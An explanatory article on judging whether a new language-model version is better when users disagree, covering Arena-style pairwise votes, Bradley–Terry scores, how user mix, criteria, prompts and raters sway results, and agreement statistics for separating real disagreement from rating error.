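# Judging whether an AI model has improved when its users disagree about what is better

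## What it means to say that a model has improved

A large language model is a program that writes text in reply to a request; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers revise them several times a year, and before each release someone has to decide whether the new version is better than the current one. Some replies can be checked, since a sum has one right result and computer code either passes its tests or fails them. But people also ask for a wedding speech, a summary of a long contract, or advice about a quarrel with a sister, and two sensible people can prefer different replies to the same request without either being mistaken.

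When users disagree about what is better, an evaluator can still turn their votes into a number. On a chart, that number looks much like a test score, but it means something different because it depends on who voted and what they wanted.

### Checking answers and asking for preferences

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) divides evaluations into those scored against "ground truth", a correct answer that the evaluators know in advance, and those scored by human preference. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are tests with ground truth. If a new version answers 91% of such questions correctly and the old one 88%, it has improved at those questions, and anyone can check the answers. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists problems with these tests, including poor construction and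 contamination (the questions appeared in the model's training data, which inflates its score). Still, people can find and fix these faults without asking what each user likes.

When there is no right answer, evaluators rely on preference. In *Lecture 8* of his course on training models with human feedback, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one from Claude and one from ChatGPT, and asks which is better. One poem is in tidy couplets, while the other is looser and has a joke about three seconds of memory.

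A rater (many papers say "annotator") is a person who makes such judgements for an evaluation or a training set. Raters stand in for the target users, the people the developer wants to improve the model for, and may resemble those users closely or hardly at all. For example, a company could sell its assistant to hospitals but collect ratings from hobbyists who like testing chatbots.

Most raters work by pairwise comparison, in which they see two responses to the same prompt and pick one or declare a tie. Chiang and colleagues chose this format for Chatbot Arena, a public website, because it needs no shared grading standard, which they could not have enforced across a large crowd of strangers. A visitor types any prompt, two unnamed models reply, and the visitor votes for one of them or presses "tie" or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024,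 about 90,000 people had cast some 240,000 votes.

The simplest summary of such votes is the win rate, the share of a model's comparisons that it wins, with a tie usually counting as half a win. Developers also use this kind of vote in training. They train a reward model on the votes to score responses, then use its scores to train the language model. Lambert points out that this compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste into a single number.

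### From votes to a score

A win rate means little until one knows the opponent, since 60% against a weak model may be worse than 45% against a strong one. The usual remedy is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each competitor one score and derives the chance of a win from the difference between two scores. On the scale that leaderboards took over from chess, a model with a lead of d points wins with probability

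P = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

When two models have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning a vote. A model with a 50-point lead is predicted to win about 57% of votes, and one with a 100-point lead about 64%. At 400 points the odds are ten to one, or about 91%. A computer finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only the differences between scores matter, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change any predicted win rate. The average score is therefore a convention, and *ArtifactArena* (2026), a tournament between things that models have built, sets it at 1,000. LMArena, the company that grew out of Chatbot Arena, computes its leaderboards with the Bradley–Terry model and an extension that accounts for the style of the answers.

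Different patterns of preference can produce the same lead. With a win rate of 57%, every person might choose the new version 57 times in 100, or 57% of people might always prefer the new version while 43% always prefer the old one. The same rate could also come from 14% wins and 86% ties, if a tie counts as half a win. The formula gives the same 50 points in all three cases, though a developer might reasonably release the new version in one case and hesitate in another.

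Scores can also mislead when the two competitors are versions of one model. Because each model has only one score, the scores fix the odds for every pair, including pairs that have never been compared. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested these predicted odds on 1.8 million Chatbot Arena votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Between versions of the same model, the logarithm of the actual odds was 1.37 times what the scores predicted, so a predicted 70% chance of winning becomes about 76%. In one such pair, yi-large-preview had a predicted 55% chance of beating yi-large but won 65% of the 229 votes that weren't ties. One explanation from choice theory is that near-copies share most of their traits, so people compare them on the few details that differ.

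The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. When Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, the multiplier for versions fell to 1.19, and in a smaller set of votes from 2025 the range of plausible values included 1, which would mean no effect. Versions of the same model also tied more often than unrelated models did, in 44% of votes compared with 35%. A developer who wants to know whether a new version beats the old one does better to compare the two head to head than to subtract one leaderboard score from another.

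### Why "better" can lack a definite answer

When votes in a direct comparison are split, one possible reason is that quality has several dimensions, and the new version has gained on some and lost on others. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a report with data up to June 2026, gives an idea of how common this is. Participants in Britain and the United States talked to two unnamed models, compared them on task performance, communication style, fluidity of interaction, and trust and ethics, and then named an overall winner. In about 42% of 48,864 votes with a clear winner, all the dimensions favored that winner, except for at most one tie. In another 41%, some dimensions favored the winner and at least two tied. In the remaining 17%, at least one dimension favored the losing model, as when a rater trusts one model more but picks the other.

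For those votes, knowing which model did better on each dimension isn't enough to decide which was better overall. One also has to decide how much, say, trust counts against ease of reading. The true share of trade-offs may well be higher than 17%, because people who like a reply tend to rate it higher on every dimension. Prolific also found that a single general impression accounted for 65% of the variation in the ratings.

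Users also weigh the dimensions differently. An experienced programmer and a beginner may agree that one reply is shorter and the other explains more, but choose differently because the programmer wants to paste the code and the beginner wants to understand it. Similarly, in the comments Prolific collected on its more long-winded models, thoroughness was both the top strength and the top weakness, with praise for "deep analysis" next to complaints about "walls of text". These users disagree in the proper sense, because their preferences would still differ if each person were asked again.

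Finally, the same person may judge the same two replies differently on different occasions. A rater in a hurry may skip the last paragraph or misread a figure, or the replies may be so close that the choice could go either way. Lambert adds that preferences drift during and after the labelling, and that they depend on how the question is framed. This kind of variation is rating error. An evaluator cannot tell it from real disagreement in a single vote, and needs repeated judgements from the same people to separate the two. Prolific's best attempts to predict which model a person would pick, using only the conversations, were right about 66% of the time. Prolific could not say whether the other third reflected real tastes that the predictors missed or inconsistency, because it had not yet given the same people the same comparisons twice.

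Collecting more votes averages out random wavering, but not differences in what people want. If the votes are independent, ten thousand of them split 52 to 48 are enough to rule out chance as the explanation for the lead. A million votes would measure the split more precisely, but would not change what the other 48% prefer.

### Better for everyone and better on average

A new version is better for everyone if no user would rather have the old one back. An evaluator can relax this demanding standard a little by requiring only that no group of users prefers the old version on the whole. "Better on average" is a much weaker standard, because it allows some people to lose as long as others' gains outweigh those losses. The result then depends on how many people of each kind the average includes.

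Suppose a model has three groups of users who vote equally often. Coders prefer the new version in 70% of their comparisons, writers in 40% and people seeking advice in 25%. The table gives the overall win rate for two mixes of users.

| Group | Win rate of the new version | Share in mix A | Adds to the total | Share in mix B | Adds to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders | 70% | 50% | 35 points | 35% | 24.5 points |
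| Writers | 40% | 30% | 12 points | 40% | 16 points |
| Advice seekers | 25% | 20% | 5 points | 25% | 6.25 points |
| All users | | 100% | **52%** | 100% | **46.75%** |

The new version wins with mix A and loses with mix B only because the proportions of users differ. The model and each group's opinion of it are the same in both columns. If the ratio of writers to advice seekers stays roughly the same, the result flips when coders make up about 44% of users, so a developer whose records are off by a few percentage points could mistake a loss for a win, or a win for a loss.

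The new version is not better for everyone in either mix. In mix A, it leads by about 14 points overall on the 400-point scale, but it leads by about 147 among coders and trails by about 191 among advice seekers. Taken alone, the 14-point lead looks like a small, harmless improvement. An announcement that "users prefer the new version" would be true of users overall but false of the two groups that together make up half of them.

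The calculation in the table is a weighted sum. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) represents an overall win rate the same way, multiplying the win rate in each category of task by that category's weight and adding the results. In the paper's account, the evaluator chooses the weights, and a heavier weight on one capability gives developers more reason to improve it. An evaluator who pools whatever votes come in has also chosen weights, namely the proportions in which people happened to vote. Averaging is only one way to combine conflicting votes, and other rules can produce different winners.

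Something similar happened with GPT-4. *Chatbot Arena* (2023), an update from LMSYS, which then ran the site, reported a score of 1201 for the March 2023 version and 1152 for the June version that replaced it. By the formula above, the March version should win about 57% of votes between the two. LMSYS offered several possible explanations. Users might really have preferred the March version. The comparison might also have been unfair, because the March version left the site before many newer models arrived and was never compared with them. Or the voters and their prompts might have changed after the switch, in which case the two scores came from different groups of voters, much like the two columns of the table.

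To find out, LMSYS put the March version back online and began comparing the two versions directly. After about 1,000 new votes, the March version was still doing well against other models. These votes came from the later public, so the result is some evidence against the idea that a change in the public explained everything. But a thousand votes spread across many opponents is a small sample, and LMSYS left the question open.

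### Why the problem grows

A model with a narrow audience has a fairly definite standard to meet. As its audience widens, people use it for more purposes, and the share of use that each purpose accounts for becomes both more important and harder to know. When LMSYS sorted 50,000 prompts from its site by topic in 2023, they already ranged from programming advice to role-play and story writing. A change that makes a model's replies brisker may help people who want programming advice but make its stories worse.

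At the same time, the gaps that evaluators can measure between models are shrinking. On the professional tests that Stanford HAI reviewed, in tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and law, as little as three percentage points separated the top 15 models. Gaps in user votes have also narrowed. In March 2026, the best models of the top four developers were within 25 points of each other on the Arena leaderboard, down from about 97 a year earlier. By the formula, the leader's expected share of votes against the fourth developer's model fell from about 64% to under 54%. Raman and colleagues found that between July 2024 and September 2026 the leader's margin shrank by 53% over the tenth model, 61% over the twentieth and 66% over the fiftieth.

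Models with similar totals can still have different strengths, however. Raman and colleagues also found that models from Google and Meta were relatively stronger in creative writing and long conversations and relatively weaker in coding and mathematics, while those from OpenAI and Anthropic had a different profile. A model with a much higher total may still win in every category, but when totals are close, the choice depends much more on what a person wants to do.

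The vote also depends more on style. Prolific separated substance-led wins, in which the more effective answer won without the help of length or flattery, from surface-led wins, in which a less effective answer won while being longer or more flattering. Surface-led wins rose from 6.6% of contests towards 9%, and the margin of substance-led wins over them fell from about 10 points in mid-2025 to about 6 points in 2026. Prolific attributes the change to more pairs coming close to a tie on substance, so that something else has to decide the vote. It does not think that the models have become more flattering.

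That explanation fits the narrowing scores, but there are reasons to be cautious about the measurement. Prolific sells access to raters, so it has a commercial interest in the view that human judgement needs closer study. AI models, not people, scored the conversations for effectiveness and flattery. Prolific calls those surface scores proxies, and it gives no margin of error for either change. If both figures use all contests as their base, they imply that substance-led wins made up only about 17% of contests at the start and that most contests fell into neither class. The distinction between substance and surface also favours one side of the disagreement, because someone who comes to a chatbot after a bad day may consider encouragement part of the help, even if an AI scorer marks it down as flattery.

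## Choosing the criterion, the users and the raters

In the example with coders, writers and advice seekers, the new version won with one mix of users and lost with another, although nobody changed their vote. An evaluator who chooses the mix after seeing the votes can get either result, perhaps without noticing. It is safer to write down beforehand which quality the comparison is about, which users it is for, which prompts the models will answer, who will judge the answers and on what scale. If the plan is poor, colleagues can then object while it is still easy to change.

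### How far a definition can move a score

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes an Intelligence Index, which is a weighted average of about ten tests. It revised the index twice in early September 2026, within days of the release of GPT-6 Astra, so the same models have scores under an older and a newer definition. In the table, the version 4.1.1 scores come from OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, and the version 4.3 scores come from Artificial Analysis.

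| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61.2 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI's previous model) | 60.9 | 47 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (a competitor) | 65.7 | 53 |

Every score was lower on the newer definition, but by different amounts. Astra beat Sol by 0.3 points on the older definition, practically no improvement, and by 6 points on the newer one. It was 4.5 points behind Fable 5.1 on the older definition and level with it on the newer one. A chart that joined Sol's old 60.9 to Astra's new 53 would even show a decline from Sol to Astra.

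The change came in two steps. In version 4.2, on 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) added tests of long office projects and of reading professional documents, and dropped a science test on which the best models had no room left to improve. Astra then led Sol by 4 points. Version 4.3 added a test of business software tasks and a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which a model uses a computer's command line. Astra beats Sol by 19.2 percentage points on the new Terminal-Bench. That test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for 1.9 of the 6 points.

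The new tasks are closer to real work, and the index is harder to game because tests with questions or answers hidden from developers now make up 45% of it, up from 20% in version 4.1. But the older result was not a mistake. The two versions average different kinds of work, and which is more relevant depends on what a user wants done.

Smaller decisions can also matter when models are close. In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the AI models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, nine times the gap between Astra and Sol on the same version. In October, the company gave four categories equal weight and removed several tests, including one on which Astra had done worse than Sol. Artificial Analysis' page *GPT-6 Astra* later listed the model's score as 57.

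A developer who has to revise a definition should therefore rescore the old version of the model under the new definition, as Artificial Analysis does with the models it lists. Publishing both results also lets readers see how much of the gain came from the model.

### One verdict, separate dimensions or a rubric

The simplest criterion is an overall verdict on which response is better. Each rater can weigh the responses' qualities as they would in real life, and the evaluator doesn't have to guess which qualities matter. However, the verdict doesn't show why the rater chose it, and raters can only take account of faults they notice.

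Raters easily miss factual errors. *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) compared people's overall scores with separate checks for particular kinds of error. The overall scores reflected most kinds fairly well but gave too little weight to factual mistakes. Tone made this worse, because raters found fewer factual errors in more assertive-sounding responses. The study used models that are now several generations old, and the problem may have shrunk as models have become more accurate.

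More recent votes suggest that it has not gone away. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, studied 135,634 votes that visitors to Chatbot Arena cast between April and July 2025. They selected mathematical questions with a definite answer, had two AI models mark the responses, and kept the 2,143 questions on which both markers agreed. In 23% of these, one response was right and the other wrong, and users chose the right one 74% of the time. Users tended to make mistakes on complicated formulas and on calculations that need precision, such as discounts, taxes and square roots. The AI markers may have made some mistakes too, but many visitors evidently did not check answers that they could have verified with a calculator.

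Where possible, it makes sense to check correctness separately instead of having raters vote on it. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) does this when comparing models on programming problems. If only one model's code passes the tests, that model wins. Style and clarity count only if both pass or both fail. For medical summaries, a doctor could check the facts first, and patients could then compare the summaries that passed.

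Rating dimensions separately gives more information than a single verdict. In Artificial Analysis's test of office projects, AI judges compare the presentation and the depth of analysis separately. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra scored about 90 points higher than Sol overall and did better on analysis, but did worse on presentation, where Sol led every other model. Someone who needs slides for a client might sensibly stay with Sol, which the combined score alone would not show.

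When raters score a response on separate dimensions, their general impression of it affects every score, as it did in Prolific's data. It can also be unclear which direction on a dimension is better. When both responses to a mathematical question were correct, users still chose a winner 56% of the time. Jung and colleagues had an AI model label the winners' traits, and the two most common were conciseness (50%) and elaboration (48%). An evaluator who treats conciseness as a virtue therefore goes against the preferences of many users who wanted more explanation. Asking raters whether the response was too short, too long or about right for them avoids this problem and shows how many hold each view.

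A rubric goes further and lists specific requirements that a response either meets or fails. The document test in the Intelligence Index has 1,275 requirements for 100 tasks, and a model gets credit for a task only if it meets all of that task's requirements. Rubrics make it easy to see what went wrong, and two graders are more likely to agree on whether a contract summary mentions the notice period than on whether it is good. But the author of the rubric decides in advance what matters, so the score can't reflect disagreement between users.

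The scoring rule also matters. On the test of business software tasks, Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for each objective completed, but a zero if the model breaks a rule. Astra leads with 68.5%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 with 66.7%. If only fully completed tasks count, Astra scores 41.6% and the nearest competitor the company lists, Claude Fable 5.1, scores 32.1%. Partial credit suits someone who will finish the job by hand, but a nearly complete task may be worth nothing to a company that wants to leave the software running overnight.

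An evaluator can usually tell from a small trial when the criterion is wrong. If ratings on five dimensions always rise and fall together, raters are scoring every dimension from one overall opinion. If a new version scores higher on the rubric but users prefer the old one, the rubric probably omits something they care about, and their comments may reveal what. If raters give an overall verdict for reasons unrelated to the planned change, the evaluator needs to ask a narrower question.

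### Which users, and which prompts

"Our users" can mean several populations. A sample of messages from the server logs counts a programmer who sends 200 messages a day 200 times as heavily as a retired teacher who sends one. A sample of accounts counts them equally, and a sample weighted by revenue may leave the teacher out. Logs also omit people who gave up on the old version because it was bad at what they wanted, and the new version may be meant to win them back. Each choice is defensible for some purpose, which the evaluator has to state.

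Public leaderboards collect votes from whoever chooses to take part. In the votes that Jung and colleagues analyzed, about 30% of the prompts concerned software and AI. More than 1,000 prompts were only a greeting, such as "hi there", and users chose a winner in 79% of those comparisons even though the replies hardly differed. The question of how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", a popular trick question for models, appeared 205 times. Many of these votes are irrelevant to a company that sells a writing assistant, and some are close to random.

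To see how much the mix matters, Jung and colleagues sorted the prompts into 53 categories and ranked the models within each. They compared each ranking with the overall one by rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation was above 0.93 for applied engineering and home maintenance, so the overall leaderboard would be a good guide for those users. It was 0.76 for simple factual queries, 0.70 for the visible parts of websites, and 0.60 for data processing and analysis. None of the eight Claude models was in the overall top 20, yet three were in the top five for data processing. The model minimax-m1 was 19th overall and first in mathematics.

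Some of this variation is noise, since rankings are less certain in categories with fewer votes, and sorting the prompts differently would give somewhat different categories. But the researchers adjusted the win rates for small samples, and the Claude models' jump is too large to dismiss easily. An evaluator can check how much a result depends on the choice of prompts by recomputing it with each large category left out. If the new version wins only when coding prompts are included, the choice of prompts has decided the outcome. Jung and colleagues built an interactive leaderboard on this idea, where people choose and weight the categories they care about and see how the ranking changes.

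People's prompts differ in phrasing as well as topic, and how someone phrases a task can change which model they prefer. Itzhak and colleagues studied "vibe-testing", in which people informally try out a model for themselves. They surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all technical users, and collected 40 public comparisons from sources such as blogs and video reviews. Of the volunteers, 82% had tested models this way, often with tasks from their own work. When asked what they looked for, 92% named correctness, 59% clarity and 41% how well the output fitted their way of working. Most (86%) had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its test scores suggested.

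The researchers then imitated this practice with 100 problems from a standard programming test. They described four kinds of user and had an AI model rewrite each problem as that user might put it. After the check for correct code, AI judges compared the solutions from that user's point of view. As a control, they also reworded the problems without adding anything about the user. The table gives the win rate of GPT-5.1 against GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same company.

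| User | Original prompt | Neutral rewording | Prompt written for that user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 3% | 6% | 77% |
| Intermediate learner | 1% | 2% | 55% |
| AI researcher | 8% | 10% | 43% |
| Advanced developer | 91% | 93% | 58% |

The beginner and the advanced developer seem to disagree almost completely when the original prompts are used, but both prefer GPT-5.1 when each has their own prompts. By default, GPT-5.1 tended to give short solutions, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutor-like ones, which suited the beginner better. Much of GPT-OSS-20B's advantage with the beginner disappeared once the prompt made clear who was asking. So some of the apparent disagreement about the models may come from having everyone judge answers to a question that only some of them would have phrased that way.

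The size of the effect is doubtful because these users were invented and the judges were AI models. The AI judges agreed with human raters in 89% of a small set of comparisons on the original prompts, but agreement was lower on the rewritten prompts, and Itzhak and colleagues call that result inconclusive. The rewritten prompts also differed in length and in the constraints they set, and a comparison between two Qwen models shifted much less. Still, the experiment is a good reason to collect prompts from the target users in their own words, with whatever background they normally supply, and to leave them unedited.

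### Who should judge

The best rater depends on what is being judged. Specialists catch errors that others miss. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2022) notes, for example, that an annual machine translation competition employs translators as raters. But specialists don't necessarily share the users' taste. A lawyer may prefer a summary of a tenancy agreement that keeps the exact legal terms, while the tenant would rather have plain words. If the product is for tenants, the lawyer should check the summaries for mistakes and the tenants should choose between the correct ones.

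Volunteers on a public site bring real prompts and cost little, but they decide for themselves whether to take part. In the survey by Itzhak and colleagues, which recruited through social media, 92% of respondents used AI tools every day. With paid raters, the evaluator can set quotas for age, language or profession, but these raters usually judge answers to other people's questions and have to guess what the person asking needed. A developer's own staff are quick to reach and know what the change was for, but they may therefore recognize the new version by its style and hope that it wins.

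On contested subjects, the raters' own opinions become part of the measurement. Jung and colleagues found 1,158 prompts about political or historical disputes in their data. In 81 comparisons with a clear winner, one response took a side and the other presented several views. The response that took a side won 54% of the time, with a plausible range from 44% to 65%. Eighty-one votes are too few to show a preference either way, and the result doesn't show whether people rewarded the side they already favored. If they did, a change in who votes would change the ranking even if the models stayed the same.

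An inexpensive way to check the choice of raters is to have a small group of target users judge some of the same pairs, perhaps 200. If the model's win rate among these users is clearly different from its win rate among the raters, the larger set of votes reflects the preferences of people other than the target users. Recording each rater's language, experience and usual tasks at the start is also worthwhile, because nobody can reliably reconstruct these afterwards.

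Screening out raters who often vote against the majority will catch careless ones, but it will also remove people with minority tastes. The remaining votes then look more consistent, and a high agreement coefficient (a statistic of how far raters agree beyond chance) would partly reflect who was removed. Questions with an obvious answer, such as a choice between a sensible reply and one about a different subject, are a fairer test of attention.

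### Ratings, pairwise votes and ties

Raters can also score each response by itself instead of choosing between two. They often use a Likert scale, typically the whole numbers from 1 to 5, and the evaluator then compares the models' average ratings. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky show that comparing averages can rank the worse model first, even with a single rater who is honest and perfectly consistent.

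Their argument starts from the rater's real opinion of a response, a number u between 0 and 5. The better model is the one with the higher average u. Since the form accepts only whole numbers, suppose that the rater rounds up, so that any opinion above 3 and up to 4 becomes a 4. Rounding up adds a remainder r, equal to the rating minus u. A model's average rating is therefore its average opinion plus its average remainder, and a model whose responses tend to lie just above a whole number gets a larger bonus. If the new version is truly better, the ratings still put it behind the old one whenever

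average u (new) − average u (old) < average r (old) − average r (new)

For example, suppose a rater values every response from the old version at 3.1 and gives each a 4. Half of the new version's responses are worth 3.9 to this rater and also get a 4, while the other half are worth 2.9 and get a 3. The new version is better on average, at 3.4 against 3.1, but its average rating is 3.5 and the old version's is 4. The ratings exceed the rater's values by 0.9 for the old version and by 0.1 for the new one. These remainders differ by 0.8, which is more than the real gap of 0.3. More ratings of the same kind would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong result.

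Because a remainder is always less than 1, a reversal can happen only when the two averages are less than one point apart, as they usually are when a developer compares two versions of one model. The proof shows that reversals can happen, but not how often. If a rater's opinions are spread evenly between the whole numbers, both models get an average remainder of about 0.5 and the error cancels out. But the evaluator sees only the ratings and can't tell from them whether the opinions are spread this way.

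Another problem is that the example assumes the steps on the scale are equally large. A rater may feel that the step from 1 to 2 (from useless to poor, say) is much bigger than the step from 4 to 5, and then averages have no clear meaning. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky cite a 2019 survey of research on text generation in which 31 of 38 papers with Likert scales treated the steps as equal, and only one of them justified it.

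When raters disagree, differences in how they use the scale matter even more. Suppose two people prefer the new version by 5 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and a third prefers the old one by 30. The average favors the old version by almost 7 points, although two of the three raters prefer the new one. The third person may care six times as much or may just give more extreme scores, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone.

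Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend using a continuous scale, which removes the rounding, and showing all raters sample responses for the top and bottom of the scale. The samples work reasonably well for translation, where raters can see a correct version. Choosing them is much harder for a wedding speech, because people would not agree on which speech deserves the top score.

For such open-ended tasks, they propose letting raters read some output from both systems and then estimate how likely they are to prefer one system to the other. They tried this on stories from human writers and from four sizes of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. The new method recovered all five of the differences they expected, while ratings on a 5-point scale recovered two. Most of those expectations assumed that larger models write better stories, which is plausible but which they could not check independently in this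 experiment.

Pairwise votes avoid most of these difficulties. Raters don't have to translate an opinion into a number, and each vote counts the same, however strongly the rater tends to express opinions. But the votes don't show how much better the winner was. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that people may like one model's responses more than half the time and still prefer the other model, because the first occasionally fails disastrously. For example, a version would win the vote if it wrote slightly better recipes 60% of the time, even if it occasionally recommended a poisonous mushroom.

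Some evaluators ask how strong the preference is, with options such as "slightly better" and "much better". This helps find serious failures, but averaging the answers is a problem because people differ in how large a difference they call "much better". A reasonable compromise is to base the win rate only on which response each rater preferred, and use the strength of the preference to decide which responses to read. Serious failures should also be counted separately, whatever the win rate.

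The evaluator also has to decide how raters can record ties. Without a tie button, people who see no difference have to pick a winner, and their votes pull the win rate towards 50%. A tie button helps only partly. In the data from Jung and colleagues, 27.5% of votes were ties, including "both bad", yet most people who sent only a greeting still chose a winner. The evaluator can measure this tendency by including pairs in which both responses come from the same version. The share of these votes that pick a winner shows how readily raters choose one even when there is no difference between versions. It is also better to record "both good" and "both bad" separately, because a new version that ties with the old one by failing at the same tasks has not reached the same standard as one that ties by succeeding.

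### How many raters for each prompt

Suppose there is money for 2,000 votes. The evaluator can show 2,000 prompts to one rater each, or 400 prompts to five raters each. With N prompts and K raters for each prompt, the variance of the average win rate is

s_p²/N + s_r²/(NK)

Here s_p² measures how much the win rate varies between prompts, and s_r² measures how much votes on the same prompt vary. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured win rate and the one that unlimited prompts and raters would give. The first term shrinks only with more prompts, while the second depends only on the total number of votes, NK.

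If s_p² = 0.04, the win rates for single prompts typically lie about 20 percentage points above or below the average. With this value and s_r² = 0.21, the results for 2,000 votes are as follows.

| Prompts | Raters per prompt | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | 1.1 points |
| 1,000 | 2 | 1.2 points |
| 400 | 5 | 1.4 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2.2 points |

If the win rate is all that matters, one rater per prompt is the best choice. A measured win rate of 52.5% would be just over two standard errors above 50% in the first design, but less than two in the third. Most statisticians would accept a gap of two standard errors as evidence of a real lead. Adding raters to the same 400 prompts can't fully make up for this, because the prompts themselves are a sample. Even with a thousand raters per prompt, the standard error would stay at about 1 point.

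With only one rater per prompt, a developer can't see where people disagree. Suppose everyone prefers the new version on half of the prompts and the old version on the other half. Each version would get 50% of the votes, just as it would if opinion were evenly split on every prompt. Five raters per prompt would reveal the difference. Every prompt would get a unanimous result in the first case, but only about 6% would in the second, where more than 60% would split three to two. In the first case the developer has tasks to fix, while in the second a fix that pleases some users may annoy others.

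A mixed design gets most of both benefits. If 1,500 randomly chosen prompts go to one rater each and another 100 go to five raters each, the total is still 2,000 votes. With the same variances as before and every vote counted equally, the standard error is 1.2 points, and the evaluator can look for disagreement on 100 prompts. Five votes are too few to estimate opinion precisely on any one prompt, but enough to estimate how common split opinion is overall.

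The formula also applies only if the votes come from many different people. If 20 raters cast 100 votes each, their personal tastes strongly affect the result. Suppose that raters' own win rates typically differ from the average by 10 points, and that this accounts for 0.01 of the 0.21 in s_r². For 2,000 prompts with one vote each, the standard error is then about 2.5 points with these 20 raters, instead of 1.1. With 200 raters who cast ten votes each, it is about 1.3. A developer who pays a small team for 2,000 votes may therefore learn much less about the users than the number of votes suggests.

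## Telling disagreement between users from rating error

When raters split over two responses, the developer needs to know how much of the split is lasting disagreement and how much is rating error. More careful rating can reduce the error, but it won't change what people want.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of pairs on which two raters make the same choice. By itself it is hard to interpret, because two people who decide by tossing coins also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, allows for this:

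κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e)

In this formula, p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement expected by chance if the two raters had picked A and B as often as they did but without regard to the responses. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often.

Suppose A is the new version, B is the old one, and two raters agree on 70% of pairs. If each rater picks A half the time, they would both pick A by chance on 25% of pairs and both pick B on another 25%. Expected agreement is then 50%, and kappa is 0.20/0.50, or 0.40. But if each picks A 80% of the time, they would both pick A by chance on 64% of pairs and both pick B on 4%. Expected agreement rises to 68%, and kappa falls to 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06.

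An evaluator can get different values of kappa from the same votes, depending on how the votes are recorded. If two raters each pick the new version 80% of the time, and it appears on the left for both of them in a random half of the pairs, each rater picks the left-hand response about half the time. Kappa could then be 0.06 with the votes recorded as "new" and "old", but 0.40 with the same votes recorded as "left" and "right". When votes are recorded by version, kappa excludes the agreement expected from both raters generally preferring the new version, and measures only whether they agree on which prompts are exceptions. A published kappa therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how often each option won.

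Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o/D_e

Here D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if all the votes were shuffled at random among the pairs. In the example, alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.50 = 0.40 or 1 − 0.30/0.32 = 0.06, the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it works with any number of raters, even if each has judged only some of the pairs. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recommend Cohen's kappa for two raters, the related Fleiss' kappa for a larger group that judges every item, and alpha when different raters see different items, as they usually do in model evaluations. Weighted versions count a large disagreement, such as "A is much better" against "B is much better", more heavily than a small one.

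An evaluator can't tell from a low agreement coefficient alone why raters disagree. Kraus and Kroll compared two automatic filters that flag controversial questions for a company's chatbot. The filters gave the same label to 87% of 7,795 questions, but kappa was only 0.09 because both passed most questions. One filter flagged 988 questions that the other passed, and the reverse happened only 23 times. The filters therefore differed mainly in strictness, but someone who saw only the kappa might have thought the labels were close to random. With human raters, carelessness, different tastes, different readings of the instructions and ratings that mostly favor one answer can all produce the same low value.

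### Asking the same people twice

Suppose 1,000 people each compare the same two wedding speeches once, and 70% pick speech A. Perhaps 700 people firmly prefer A and 300 firmly prefer B, or perhaps everyone wavers and picks A with probability 0.7. Adding more voters wouldn't show which is true, because 70% of them would pick A either way. An agreement coefficient wouldn't help either, because two people chosen at random would agree 58% of the time in both cases. They would both pick A with probability 0.49 and both pick B with probability 0.09.

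The difference appears when the same people vote again. People with firm preferences repeat their choice every time, but people who waver repeat it 58% of the time, no more often than they agree with a stranger. The table also includes a mixed population, in which 64% of people have firm preferences, split 70 to 30, and the rest waver.

| | Everyone is firm | Mixed | Everyone wavers |
|---|---|---|---|
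| Votes for A | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Two different people agree | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| The same person repeats their choice | 100% | 85% | 58% |

An evaluator can work backwards from these rates. If R is the repeat rate and C is the agreement between different people, the share of the variation in votes that comes from stable differences between people is

(R − C)/(1 − C)

For the mixed population this is 0.27/0.42, or about 64%. The formula works because a person who picks A with probability p repeats their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². The average of this repeat probability over everyone exceeds C by twice the variance of p between people, and 1 − C is twice the total variance of a single vote. With 200 independent repeat votes and a repeat rate of 85%, the standard error of R is about 2.5 points. If the evaluator knows C well, the 64% has a standard error of about 6 points.

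A 70% win rate can mean different things for a release, depending on whether users' preferences are firm. If they are, 30% of users will be worse off with the new version. If every user wavers between the two versions, the new one is slightly better for everyone, and the 30% who voted against it on one occasion don't have different needs from the rest.

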